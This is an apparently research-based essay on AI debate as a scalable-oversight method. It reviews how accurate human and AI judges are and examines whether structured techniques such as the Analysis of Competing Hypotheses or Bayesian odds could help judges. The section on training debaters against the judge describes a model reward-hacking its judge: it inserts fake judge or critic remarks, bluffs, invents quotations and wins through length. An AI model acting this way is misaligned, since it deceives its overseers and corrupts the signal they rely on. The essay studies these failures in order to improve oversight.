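# Structured comparison of hypotheses as an aid to judging AI debates

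## What is an AI debate, and what would it mean to structure the judge's reading?

An AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, knows less than the debaters. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors could not do or check alone. Structured comparison of hypotheses comes from intelligence analysis. Agencies teach analysts to weigh rival explanations by a fixed written procedure because they distrust the conclusions people reach by simply reading the file. A debate judge also has to weigh rival explanations, but at present usually does so just by reading the debate.

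*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes the transcript of a debate about what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier in an old science-fiction story. One AI debater argued that he is looking for a source of protein, the other that he is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists. The debaters could read the story, but the human judge could not. Each debater offered a line of dialogue, one about research for a meat trust and the other about thrill tourists, and insisted that its own line was Paul's. Software checked whether quotations matched the story's wording, but not who was speaking. After three rounds, the judge wrote that it was hard to tell whose line was whose, was somewhat reassured that the tourist line was highlighted as a genuine quotation, and chose the tourist answer with 55% confidence.

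Paul is there for the protein. In the story, the narrator asks Paul his business, Paul answers, and the narrator then says his own job involves the tourists. Khan and colleagues attribute the error to the debater with the right answer, who kept repeating one line instead of choosing an excerpt that showed who said it. That seems fair, but the judge's reason was also bad. The meat-trust line appears word for word in the story too, so the highlighting favoured neither side.

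A judge's verdicts matter because developers can train AI systems on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards higher ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar problem with an AI judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward went up while the accuracy of the solutions went down. When a critic attacked each solution first, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, but only if the critic had a word limit. Without one, the critic won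 almost every time by writing at length.

Human judges have their own exploitable habits. The *Cognitive Science* agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and cognitive biases among the likely sources of systematic error in human ratings. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors during training, whereas random errors mostly add noise. Systematic errors also matter when nobody trains on the verdict and a person only wants to check an answer before acting on it.

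### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game while at OpenAI. Irving later recalled, in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that it grew out of Christiano's work on breaking hard questions into easier ones. Their basic version has five steps:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
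4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They illustrate how they hope debate will work with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, not every consideration about Alaska and Bali, but that line is informative because each side had a strong reason to attack the other's weakest point.

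In an analogy from complexity theory, the judge H can perform only quick checks on a question q. When Alice makes one statement x and Bob one reply y, Alice can guarantee a win if there is an x that H accepts whatever y Bob chooses, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, a perfectly played debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single agent's answer can settle only problems in the smaller class NP.

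Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number, and how many lie below half of it. If her total is false, her count for one of the two halves must be false, and Bob says which. They keep halving that range until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge settles the debate by testing that number.

The rules of the game provide all the structure here, and the judge only does some addition and subtraction and checks one number. Most experiments with language models have relaxed this structure, so the judge reads a whole transcript and forms an overall view of it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments do this.

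In their version, the experimenters take a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign one answer to each debater. The debaters write their arguments for each round simultaneously, in at most 150 words, and can rebut each other from the second round on. After three rounds, the judge picks an answer and gives a confidence between 5% and 95%. In a variant, the judge may also ask questions between rounds.

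Michael and colleagues had the judge state a probability for each answer before the debate began, revise it every turn and choose when to stop. They scored the judge at log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Without the length penalty, the Tangier judge, with 45% on the truth, would have scored −1.15, and a judge with 85% on the truth would have scored −0.23. Under this rule, a judge does best on average by reporting honest beliefs. Asking for a probability beforehand also lets researchers distinguish what the judge already thought from what the judge learned in the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, likewise recorded each judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate.

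Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge questions it before deciding. The consultant gets twice as many words as each debater, so that the judge has about as much to read per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one possibly dishonest expert has nobody to contradict it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because half of the consultants are told to defend a wrong answer. They therefore added "open" consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, and direct question-answering, in which the judge gets no help from a stronger model.

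These comparisons vary what the judge sees. They leave alone what the judge does with it.

### Free reading and three alternatives

Free reading means judging a transcript with no prescribed procedure for weighing its contents. Irving and colleagues offered a sample instruction, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing," that leaves the judge to decide how to find that agent. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the worry that a debate could grow too long for a person to follow.

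Some evidence suggests that how the judge reads matters, at least for AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic commented on a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. It did not help when the judge only summarised the objections as testimony. The study covered only five pairs of models, and the two conditions held or failed together, so the results don't show how much verifying the objections helped by itself.

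One way to impose structure is a matrix. The judge lists the items of evidence in rows and the competing answers in columns, and rates how well each item fits each answer. The best-known technique of this kind is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), whose user prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. For the Tangier debate a matrix might look like this:

| Item in the transcript | Paul seeks protein | Paul scouts for tourists |
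|---|---|---|
| The meat-trust line is in the story | fits | fits |
| The tourist line is in the story | fits | fits |
| The "tourist" debater grants that Paul mentions the meat trust, as a side detail | fits | fits less well |

The matrix makes it easy to see that the first two rows are useless for choosing between the answers. The third row records a second-round concession that the judge's written explanation does not mention.

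An argument map is a diagram of claims, with links showing which claims support or attack others. In a map of this debate, the claim that Paul scouts for tourists would rest on the tourist line, which supports it only if Paul is the speaker. The opponent disputes that he is, and no quotation in the transcript settles it. Drawing the map would show the judge that the whole case depends on this one unsupported claim.

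Filling in a matrix or drawing a map is easy when you already know the answer. The actual judge might have rated the highlighted tourist line as strong support and reached the same wrong verdict after more work.

The remaining option is to calculate with probabilities explicitly. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave British intelligence analysts an exercise that supplies convenient numbers. A detainee belongs to one of four invented tribes, and the analysts know each tribe's share of the population and how common various traits are in each. Take just two of the tribes, the Conda (30% of the population) and the Dengo (45%), and suppose that the detainee speaks Zimban, as 75% of Conda and 25% of Dengo do:

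- Before the evidence: 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3, so the odds on Conda are 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.
- After the evidence: 2/3 × (0.75 / 0.25) = 2, so the odds on Conda are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

The 40% is the prior probability and the 67% is the posterior probability. The multiplier, 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes's rule is that the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

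Evidence is diagnostic between two hypotheses when its likelihood ratio differs from one, so the same item can be diagnostic against one alternative but not another. The detainee is also under 40, which is true of 90% of Conda and 90% of Dengo. The ratio is therefore one, and the odds do not change, even though the fact fits Conda well. Only 10% of the Bango, another of the tribes, are under 40, so against the Bango the same fact would multiply the odds on Conda by nine.

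The highlighting in the Tangier debate has a likelihood ratio of about one, so a judge who began at 50% should have stayed there. The concession deserves more weight. A judge who thought it twice as likely if Paul really was after protein as if he wasn't would move from 50% to 67% confidence that he was. But the factor of two is a guess, because a debate judge has to make up the percentages that the analysts in the tribe exercise were given.

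### What counts as doing better

Researchers who test such procedures measure different things, including accuracy and coherence. Accuracy is agreement with the truth or with a known correct probability. In a debate it is usually the share of verdicts that are right, and in the tribe exercise it is the distance between the analyst's probability and the correct one. Coherence is the agreement of a person's probabilities with one another. For instance, the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses should sum to one. The Tangier judge's implied probabilities, 55% and 45%, were coherent because they summed to one, but they favoured the wrong answer.

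A judge is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right over many cases. For example, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence should be right. A judge can be calibrated without being accurate. One who said 50% in every debate between a right and a wrong answer would be perfectly calibrated, but would not help anyone tell which answer was right. The human judges in the debates run by Khan and colleagues were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied.

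Other researchers look for a reduction in bias, especially confirmation bias, which is the tendency to seek or weigh evidence in favour of a hypothesis one already prefers. Whether less bias improves accuracy depends on the judge's first impression. A judge who sticks to first impressions does well when they are right, so a procedure that makes that judge more willing to reconsider will lead them to abandon some correct answers.

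The quality of written reasoning is the measure furthest from accuracy. A full and orderly explanation can still contain a mistake, though it helps a reviewer find it. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce compared a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. They did not establish that these reports were more often right, and they note that the agencies' own quality reviews do not attempt to assess accuracy either.

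Mandel and colleagues found these gaps among analysts. Those who used ACH judged the usefulness of the evidence better than a control group did, but gave slightly less accurate probabilities.

### How the techniques became standard

A structured analytic technique is a step-by-step procedure for reasoning about evidence, developed for intelligence analysts. Richards Heuer, Jack Davis and others introduced such techniques in the United States, where they were optional for years. Official reviews later blamed intelligence failures partly for the attacks of September 11, 2001 and for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which came after intelligence agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. The reforms that followed aimed, among other things, to remove bias from analysts' judgment. According to Mandel and colleagues, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made structured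 techniques mandatory in US intelligence production, and Britain and other Western countries adopted much the same reforms.

Intelligence agencies did little to test ACH and similar techniques. A 2009 US government handbook called ACH highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence. Heuer observed that year that no part of the intelligence community had the charter or the resources to test the techniques systematically. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few relevant experiments were old and had mixed results.

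The case for the techniques rested mostly on plausibility. If people are prone to a known error, and a technique targets that error and seems to work, we can reasonably expect some benefit. Many analysts complained that the techniques took too long, and some critics thought them inferior to unaided expert judgment. They are still in use despite these objections. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) treats them as part of an analyst's methods and argues for aligning them better with forecasting methods.

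We could easily repeat this history with AI debates, since a matrix or a map looks like an obvious improvement on just reading. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether human judges pick the right answer more often when they have to fill in a matrix, draw a map or work through the odds. The evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from analysts working on invented cases, people learning to diagram arguments and AI judges following prompts. In much of this work, the material being judged did not come from two opponents who were each trying to win.

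## How accurately do judges decide when they simply read the debate?

In experiments published between 2023 and 2026, people who simply read a debate picked the right answer 54% to 88% of the time. The tasks probably explain more of this range than the readers do. In some experiments the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, and in others the judge already had an opinion. A matrix or a map has to beat free reading on the same task, so each percentage is a baseline only for the task it came from.

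### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and the debates lasted one or two turns. Neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to a 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues.

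Michael and colleagues had more success with QuALITY a year later. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. The judge saw only the arguments and short quotations from a science-fiction story. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4 for consultancies, and judges saw only about 3.5% of the story in them.

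Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges did well in GPT-4 consultancies partly because the model was bad at arguing for false answers, a weakness that newer models can't be assumed to share.

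Khan and colleagues used a stronger debater, GPT-4-Turbo, and had it write 16 versions of each argument so that another model could select the most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48% accurate, respectively. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the AI judge's accuracy, while making the consultants more persuasive lowered it, as advocates of debate had hoped.

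The team in that experiment recruited 30 human judges, trained and tested them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. Their 88% accuracy is a demanding baseline because it comes from selected and practised people, working without any prescribed procedure.

### Why hiding the text flatters debate

A judge who hasn't read the story starts close to 50% accuracy by design, so almost any genuine quotation gives the judge new information. The human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 78% when they could question a consultant that had read the story, and to 88% when an opponent was added. Even some of that last 10-point gain may come from the opponent quoting lines that a lone consultant would have left out, rather than from the judge weighing arguments better.

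Elasky and colleagues similarly note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from retrieving evidence. In a 2024 study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had AI judges decide questions in mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden, and debate's lead over consultancy was also smaller. Debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

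Whether the judge can see the text matters for any structured procedure. If the text is hidden, a matrix can only arrange what the debaters chose to quote, so even a careful judge will miss a decisive line that the honest debater never quotes. If the judge can see the whole text and check claims against it, how the judge reads should have more effect on accuracy.

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the AI judges could see both the coding or logic problem and the proposed answer. The judges were scored on the average of how well they identified right answers and how well they identified wrong ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. Cutting the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in those three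 pairs.

In the other two pairs, adding a critic made no difference to the score, and the judges checked less. Under consultancy, one judge had worked through the problem independently in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic in the transcript, that share fell to between 16% and 31%. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later write-up with added mathematics problems, describes the condition as a threshold: debate beats consultancy when the weak judge is capable enough to begin with.

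### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues ran debates about obscure science-fiction stories, and few judges had a strong opinion beforehand. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. People often do have strong opinions about real questions, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had already made up their minds.

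Researchers surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and recruited 68 of them as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

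The abstract's figure of +15.2% for judges with mainstream views is the gap between their final accuracy in debate (71.1%) and in consultancy (55.9%). Their gain from debate was 6.9 points, about the same as the sceptics' 7.0. Much of the gap arose because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate. Judges in either group who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. This is worrying because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

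The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, 64% and 62%, so a judge's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would get a specific claim right. Confidence in the specific answer mattered more, since debate corrected 62% of the initially wrong judges who had low confidence but only 33% of those who had high confidence.

Judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, but their calibration was still poor. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy, while answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

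### The 2026 experiments with 507 people

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest set of experiments with human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, on ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Neither copy had a hidden text to quote from. The judges were English speakers recruited online, and each read one debate or questioned one consultant.

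One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The first debater cited Concorde and the 1973 ban. The second replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who remembers Concorde can easily see that this reply is wrong, but other readers have only two confident accounts and no quotations to check.

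There were five conditions. In one, people answered a question about a related subtopic after the debate, to test whether the correction carried over. In two others, people discussed the question afterwards, either with other participants or with two AI models. The table gives accuracy and average confidence before and after the debate or consultancy, and excludes the discussions.

| Condition | People | Accuracy | Confidence (0–100) |
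|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Debate, before discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% → 63.0% | 56 → 66 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% → 54.3% | 63 → 71 |

(These groups add up to 493, slightly fewer than the paper's total of 507.)

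The second row is the only one of the five in which accuracy changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .028). Of the 92 people in that row, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse. In consultancy, 43% switched, about equally in both directions, so accuracy did not improve, but confidence rose considerably.

Still, 57.6% is not high, since random guessing would get at least 53 of 92 answers right about 9% of the time. The improvement looks large partly because this group happened to start below chance. The people in the last two rows had done the same thing up to that point, so we can combine the three groups. Of these 324 people, 157 were right before the debate (48%) and 190 after it (59%). Random guessing would rarely produce that many right answers, so the effect is probably real. A better estimate for this kind of question is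 that free reading raises accuracy by about 10 points, not 16, to roughly 59%.

People's confidence was a partial guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate group with the human discussion group and found that 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75%, and just 28% of the verdicts met it.

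### Several readers instead of one

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. After three to ten minutes of discussion among people, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose another five points. Discussion with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, moved accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change within the range of chance.

Voting did better. In a reanalysis, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

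A rise of nearly 20 points sounds far better than anything a single reader achieved, but much of it is arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. This pushes the result away from 50% in whichever direction the individuals already lean:

- At p = 0.485, the accuracy of the 324 people before the debate, the majority would be right 47.8% of the time.
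- At p = 0.586, their accuracy after it, the majority would be right 62.8% of the time.

The second figure almost exactly matches what the researchers found. Voting adds about four points to a single reader's accuracy, and weighting the votes by confidence adds a little more (two groups out of 72). The gain is modest but easy to get, and a structured procedure that takes one judge three times as long ought to be compared with three people reading freely and voting.

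### AI models as the judge

The same paper reports mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though a drop of that size could be chance (p = .068), and its accuracy fell by a similar amount after consultancy. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

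The paper's title seems a bit strong in saying that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. The larger models started with an accuracy of 85% or above, presumably because the facts were in their training data, so they had few judgments to correct. Even after Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate and the human judges improved, Claude was still far more accurate than they were.

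To create more errors to correct, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate then tended to entrench Claude Sonnet 4 in its starting belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4% to 20% with the false belief. It is doubtful that a model instructed to believe something responds like a person who believes it, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt gave conflicting instructions, since it also told the model to revise its view if the debate gave it good reason.

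Panels of AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy either. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, but discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised it from 58% to 64%.

### What happens when debaters train against the judge

All of these figures come from debaters that were not trained against the judge in question. Debate was originally intended as a training method, and training changes the arguments the judge reads. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear benefit from such training. Models that practised debating against copies of themselves gave judges more useful debates, whereas earlier attempts at training had shown no significant gain.

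In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic improved peak accuracy only slightly, and it mattered more that it prevented the later decline in accuracy.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, though nobody had changed the judge. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solution step by step.

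A critic does not guarantee that the judge will decide accurately. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited it to 50 words, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply fixed much of the problem. Another team, whose results Kenton and colleagues discuss, trained on easier problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

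Kenton and colleagues also asked the solver to set out its work in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, although one might expect such steps to make errors easier to spot. The researchers suspect that the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics. The format structured the debater's work rather than the judge's, but the result suggests that tidier material may not produce better verdicts.

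### Where judges go wrong, and how much room is left

Michael and colleagues went through every wrong verdict in their human debates and labelled its causes, often more than one per debate. There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough:

| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
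| The dishonest debater played to a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% |

A procedure for weighing evidence can't address the first cause, and stopping too early can be prevented more simply by making judges wait for another round. Such a procedure is best suited to the second cause, because a judge who has to enter every argument in a matrix or a map is less likely to overlook one. The second cause applied to about nine of the 154 debates. If a procedure had corrected all nine decisions without causing new errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%.

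The judges' accuracy could not have been much higher. The goal of these experiments, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is for a judge who has not read the story to match an expert who has. Michael and colleagues put that ceiling at about 92.5%, because some of the questions are faulty or arguable. Their better judges were already at about that level. The top two got all 36 of their debates right, and the top half all scored at least 90%. The 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues recorded leaves even less room for improvement. On questions like these, a structured procedure would mostly help the weaker judges, and it would have to avoid slowing down or confusing the good ones.

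People who already have an opinion leave much more room for improvement, and they make different errors. Of the 324 people in the three debate groups run by Carro and colleagues, 134 gave the wrong answer after reading. Of those, 109 had given the same wrong answer before reading, and the debate had misled only 25. Most of the possible improvement would therefore come from getting people to abandon a wrong first answer, but a procedure that does this must not also change the minds of the 132 who were right both before and after reading. Some of the 109 may have read the debate well and found the honest debater unconvincing. We can't tell how many, because the experiment did not measure how often an ideal reader could have found the truth in those transcripts.

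## How does the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses work, and how does it differ from Bayes's rule?

In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, most of the people who ended with the wrong answer had started with it. The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is meant to make people less attached to their first answer. Its inventor, the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, came to the problem through the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet KGB defector, as Mandel and Tetlock recount in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018). A series of suspicious events suggested that the KGB had sent Nosenko to spread disinformation. Heuer concluded that American intelligence had not tried hard enough to find other explanations.

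Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), published by the CIA, collects articles he wrote for its analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer says that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, look for information that supports it and stop once they have enough. They never check whether that information would support other answers just as well, and much of it would. He thought that few people could keep three to seven hypotheses in mind while comparing every item with all of them, so his method has analysts make the comparison on paper.

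### The eight steps

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and an analyst can't choose a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Heuer also warns against dropping a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't. Otherwise you will tend to notice only what somebody has reported, and your assumptions may settle the matter without your realising it.
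3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and rate how consistent it is with every hypothesis. This guards against crediting the favourite with evidence that fits its rivals equally well. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which tells a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.
4. Reword, merge or add hypotheses where the matrix shows a need, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart. A long list of useless items can otherwise look like a strong case.
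5. Work down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The likeliest is usually the one with the least evidence against it. This step is a corrective to people's habit of giving more weight to support than to contrary evidence.
6. Find the few items that drive the conclusion, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or if someone had planted them. Heuer thought that failed analyses often rested on a key assumption that nobody had challenged.
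7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and why you rejected the ones you did. "Probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, so a reader who hears only about the favourite may not prepare for the alternatives.
8. Write down which future events would change your mind. It is then harder to explain them away when they happen.

Heuer illustrates the procedure with India's nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence agencies had reported no sign that India would test soon. He argues that an analyst using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. If India hid them well, the agencies would have seen nothing whether or not it was preparing a test, so the likelihood ratio of seeing nothing was close to one. ACH and Bayes's rule agree here. The reasoning is sound, although such an example is easy to choose in hindsight.

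A debate judge could skip some of the steps. The experimenters supply both answers, so the judge doesn't need to brainstorm hypotheses, and step 8 matters only if the judge can ask for another round. Any benefit would therefore have to come mostly from steps 2 to 6.

### From a matrix to a score

Heuer let analysts fill in the matrix with pluses and minuses or any other notation they liked. He called the count of minuses a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest, and he added, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision."

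Later versions are more mechanical. Mandel and colleagues describe a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely. Some versions also adjust for the credibility of the evidence. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes one in which a highly inconsistent item counts 2 points against a hypothesis, but 1.4 if its credibility is low and 2.8 if its credibility is high. A program from the Palo Alto Research Center calculates the totals from ratings that analysts choose from menus.

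Mandel and colleagues give an example in which this scoring goes wrong, with two hypotheses, A and B, and five items of evidence. The first three columns of the table are theirs. The likelihood ratios are assumptions chosen to roughly match the ratings, and the last column gives their product.

| Item | Rating for A | Rating for B | Assumed likelihood ratio, A over B | Odds on A so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
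| 1 | +2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | 4 | 128 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 1/3 | about 43 |

Under ACH, A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B is more likely. Only the last row affects the result. Step 4 would not have changed this, because the two ratings differ in every row and there is nothing to delete.

Bayes's rule for several items is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₅

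Here LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of item 1, and so on. With the ratios in the table, the product is 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 1/3, or about 43. If A and B were initially equally likely and are the only possibilities, the probability of A is now 43/44, or about 98%.

The answer depends on the ratios. B would tie with A only if item 5 were 128 times as probable under B as under A. Some evidence is that strong, but an ACH user can't record that strength because the lowest score is −2.

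### Where the two methods part

The biggest difference in this example is that the scoring in step 5 of ACH discards support. Heuer distrusted support because anyone can list a lot of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis. But step 4 has already removed the evidence that fits all the hypotheses, so the remaining support helps to tell them apart.

The distinction between support for A and evidence against B also depends partly on wording. Suppose an item of evidence has an 80% probability under A and a 20% probability under B. One analyst might rate it highly consistent with A and neutral for B, while another rates it consistent with A and inconsistent with B. Both describe a likelihood ratio of 4, but only the second analyst's rating changes the score.

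Adding up points can be valid. An analyst who scored each item by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and added the total to the logarithm of the prior odds, would apply Bayes's rule exactly.

ACH also leaves out the prior odds. The tribe exercise from the first section shows how much this can matter. The detainee has twelve known traits in all, and the table compares the correct probabilities with those an analyst would get by handling all twelve perfectly but ignoring the tribes' sizes.

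| Tribe | Share of population | Probability with the shares | Probability without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

Without the shares, the rarest tribe appears most likely. Heuer's second step lets an analyst list "few people are Acanda" as evidence, but nothing in the procedure prompts this. Dhami and colleagues examined the analysts' written work on this exercise and found that 3 of the 25 who used ACH took the shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who worked in their own way. Leaving out the priors would do little harm if a debate judge finds both answers equally plausible at the start, but more if the judge knows something about the subject.

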